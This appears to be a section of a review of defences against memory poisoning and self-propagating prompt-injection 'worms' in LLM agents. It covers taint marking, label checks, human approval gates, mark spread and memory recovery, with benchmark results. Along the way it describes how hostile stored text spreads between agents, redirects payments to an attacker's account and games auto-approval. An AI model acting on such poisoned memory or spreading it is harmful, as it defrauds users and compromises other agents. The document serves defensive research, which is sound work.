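*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies hostile text that spreads by getting each agent to save it and pass it on. In controlled tests on three open-source agent frameworks, one message spread through a chain of three agents with no further human action. Turning off file writing only stopped the text from persisting, and turning off messaging only stopped it from spreading.

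Their defence, RTW-A, follows a simple marking rule:

1. When a model reads anything untrusted, the program running the agent marks the model's state as contaminated.
2. Everything the model then writes carries a mark, including summaries in its own words.
3. Any model that later reads a marked file becomes contaminated too.

Only something outside the model, such as a fixed validation program or a person's approval, can clear a mark on the model's output.

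This resembles LOMAC, but LOMAC fixes each file's level by its location. Here, a clean file becomes marked when a contaminated agent writes to it. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark, because the mark is attached to the file, not just to its name.

A contaminated model can still summarise text and write ordinary files, but it needs approval to send messages, run commands or change files that agents load automatically. The program also won't show a marked file to a model that can still do those things without approval. An ordinary program may still check the file and report an error code. In the Acme example, Tuesday's session would have to lose the payment tool, or require approval to use it, before the model could read Monday's note.

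Files that load automatically have stricter rules because changing one affects every later session:

- Nobody can change the agent's identity and policy files while it is running. An administrator has to update them separately.
- The agent can write to short-term task files only for a limited period.
- Notes for long-term memory wait in a separate store. The program admits a note to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed form, comes from a permitted source, has limited scope and authority, and expires soon enough.

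Zha and Wang prove that under these rules an attacker's text can't go through all three steps of being saved, read again and used to drive a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the program detects every relevant read and action, and it doesn't cover errors in the clearing procedures. A note of the form "supplier, account number" could match the required format exactly and still contain the attacker's number, so the protection depends heavily on which sources the policy permits.

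The experimental evidence is thin. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. They give no success rates or task scores, and they leave measuring the slowdown to future work.

### SPA: labels that return with the data

*SPA* stores every result as a value, its label, and a description of what the value represents. The planner writes the description before the tool runs, so hostile text in the result can't affect it.

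When the user makes another request, the planner receives only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan, including steps that retrieve stored values and restore their labels. A checker follows the labels through the plan before any of it runs. On Tuesday, the planner would receive a description of the stored Acme invoice and write a plan to pay it. The checker would reject the plan because it sends an untrusted account number to the payment tool.

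To test this, *SPA*'s developers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into between two and five successive requests. These are the results with GPT-5.4 nano:

| Measure | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Needed result retrieved, if an earlier request had stored it | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The planner can evidently find what it needs from descriptions alone. The label checks are much more restrictive and rejected about 45% of runs. *SPA* has no endorsement step yet, so it would also block payment of a genuine invoice.

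The attacks almost always failed even without the labels, so the results give little evidence of the labels' value. When the developers let the planner read stored values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks barely test delayed poisoning.

### PerMIT: approval before stored text becomes readable

PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, adds the approval step that *SPA* lacks. It labels each stored item as typed by the user, approved by the user, written by the agent, or untrusted. All tool output starts as untrusted. The main model can read the first three kinds, but it sees an untrusted item only as a *handle*, a name that reveals nothing about the contents. A quarantined model can search and summarise the untrusted items, but its summaries stay untrusted.

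The agent can be allowed to read its own notes because the model that writes them hasn't read any unapproved text. The notes still don't authorize anything, so the agent can use a value with a sensitive tool only if the user typed or approved it for that tool.

If the agent passes a handle to a tool, PerMIT shows the user the exact value, its source and the original request. If the user approves, PerMIT creates a trusted copy for that tool and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. The agent can reuse the copy with the same tool without asking again, but it needs another approval to use the value with another sensitive tool.

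On Tuesday, the user would therefore see account number 4471, with the invoice listed as its source. PerMIT guarantees that the payment tool receives exactly the number on the screen. It doesn't verify that the number belongs to Acme, so a user who approves the payment without checking the number elsewhere still pays the attacker.

These rules are the basis for the two theorems described earlier, one on the values that reach sensitive tools and one on the decision to act. Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs in Lean.

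#### How many approvals it needs

In tests on 120 harmless checks, PerMIT requested approval 98 to 125 times, depending on the models, or roughly once per check. Language models gave the approvals, so the tests don't measure how long people would take or how carefully they would read each request.

These automated approvers wrongly rejected 8–32% of harmless requests with the four main models tested. PerMIT scored 83–93% on a set of memory tasks when the agent's own model acted as approver, and 89–97% when the approver was always right.

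Trojan Hippo is a benchmark in which a poisoned email sits in an agent's memory until a later session. Up to 80% of attacks succeeded in the worst configurations without any defence, and none succeeded when a model acted as approver. But even an approver that accepted everything let through at most 10%, so the attacks didn't test the approvers very hard.

### How quickly marks spread through memory

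If every note inherits the marks of whatever the model had read, a long-lived agent may end up with very little trusted memory. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured this spread while studying how to delete a message and everything an agent had derived from it. The paper counts a note as derived from everything in the model's context when the model wrote it, so deleting a message means deleting the same notes that would be marked if the message were untrusted.

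Suppose a fraction p of all messages is untrusted, and f original messages lie behind a note, either directly or through earlier summaries. The chance that the note is marked is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are untrusted, a note based on 4 messages has a 3.9% chance of being marked, and one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. Summaries raise f quickly because each one depends on every message it summarizes.

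Ameur and colleagues varied how much of a conversation a small model read before writing each note. The answer score, taken before any deletion, measures how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100.

| What the model read | Notes affected by 1% of messages | Notes affected by 10% | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
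| 8 messages | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| A whole session and earlier summaries | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

With a larger model and more conversations, 1% of messages affected 73.0% of notes written from whole sessions, but 3.8% of notes written from four messages. So writing notes from short passages is the easiest way to keep marks from spreading, and in these tests it also improved the answers.

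These figures assume that the affected messages are scattered at random. An agent's untrusted messages probably cluster in certain sessions, so fewer notes would be marked. But an email assistant may get far more than 10% of its text from strangers, and keeping passages short can't make that text trusted.

Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule that counted only the three most similar items in the context as sources. With the larger model and whole sessions, this rule missed some links, which left the topics of 13 of 71 deleted secrets in readable notes. In a trust system, such misses would carry the same risk as *Sightline*'s.

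### Ways to recover trusted memory

#### Expiry

*memorywire*, a common format for agent memory proposed by Munirathinam (2026), includes an operation that deletes, archives or demotes old entries. The operation can also select entries by type, low confidence or lack of recent use.

Expiry limits how long a poisoned note can do harm, but an attack may need to use the note only once. Without expiry, a poisoned note doesn't become less effective on its own. Jiang and colleagues report that, with no defense in place, attacks on Trojan Hippo were no less successful after as many as 100 harmless sessions. Zha and Wang also require expiry dates, but they don't measure how much the dates help.

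An agent can also lose track of when information expires. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker's document gives payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent remembers the payment details but not the date, and in July it sends money to the wrong account. The program should therefore store the expiry date separately from the text. A summary should inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources, so that rewriting an old note doesn't extend it.

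#### Rollback

*Rollback* returns memory to an earlier version. Restoring a complete snapshot is simple, but it discards every good memory saved after the snapshot, and someone has to know when the memory was poisoned. Johansson pointed out the same difficulty with restoring a hacked computer from backup. A record of where each note came from would supply the date. Munirathinam reports that such a record was the most useful feature for recovering a poisoned memory in PurgeBench, a companion benchmark.

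Removing only the bad memories is harder. Chen and colleagues poisoned agents' memories and then asked the agents to repair them. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56.1%. The best and worst setups, at 93% and 21%, used the same memory system but different agent programs and models.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record had no detectable effect on what remained in the summaries. Rewriting the summary, deleting it or replacing it with a redaction notice all worked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that recovery reaches only the derived items that someone has found.

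Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, avoids the search by encrypting each note with a key computed from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable, including copies in old backups. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered none of 71 deleted secrets, but recovered 67 when each item had an independent key.

Restoring an agent's memory can't undo a payment or recall an email. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one method that traces which actions relied on a faulty memory and repeats only the affected steps, though some faults came back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works and found only 27 with any form of rollback, and none that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it used.

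#### Rebuilding from trusted sources

An agent can also delete every marked note and write new ones from the messages that are still trusted. This remedy has the best evidence of the four, though Ameur and colleagues tested it for deleted messages. With the larger model and whole-session notes, deleting 1% of messages and everything derived from them cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rebuilding the notes raised the score to 27.9 and took one model call for each affected session.

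An agent can rebuild its memory only if it has kept the original messages with accurate labels. Rebuilding also can't replace a fact that came only from an untrusted source. For example, the agent could rebuild its notes about the user's preferences, but not the amount on Acme's invoice.

#### Human endorsement

Someone has to decide whether to trust the source of a fact like that amount. PerMIT asks for this decision when the agent is about to use a value. *memorywire* can instead ask when the agent saves a value. It shows a reviewer how the new entry would change the memory and hides the entry from the agent until the reviewer approves it. Asking at the time of use seems better for values such as account numbers, because the reviewer can see what the agent is about to do with them. It also avoids questions about notes that the agent never uses.

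*memorywire* has an optional feature that automatically approves a type of change after a reviewer has approved it several times in a row. This saves work, but an attacker could submit harmless changes first to earn automatic approval.

### Memories already passed to other agents

By the time someone finds a bad note, other agents may have copied it. Under Zha and Wang's rule, an agent can treat messages from other agents as untrusted, which protects it even if the sender's mark has been lost. Confidentiality labels have to stay with the data, because the receiver can't tell from the text alone who may read it.

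Removing a note after other agents have read it is much harder. *Always-On Agents* found no established way to roll back memory across several agents. Linera's encryption covers copies of its encrypted files, but not text that another agent has already read and saved. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that a cleaned agent can pick up the same bad note again from a shared document.

PerMIT's shared memory is designed to stop bad entries before they spread widely. In its tested setup, ten users or agents must approve an entry before others can use it without approving it themselves. A qualifying rejection freezes this process and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twenty votes in favour restore the entry, and twelve against remove it.

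Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of gaining general acceptance on each attempt. This assumes that honest reviewers catch poison at least 60% of the time and that the attacker controls only two identities. The risk is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as agents built on the same model might. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 poisoned entries gained general acceptance.

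People can still use a disputed entry if they approve it themselves. The dispute doesn't cancel users' earlier approvals, so their agents can keep using their own copies.
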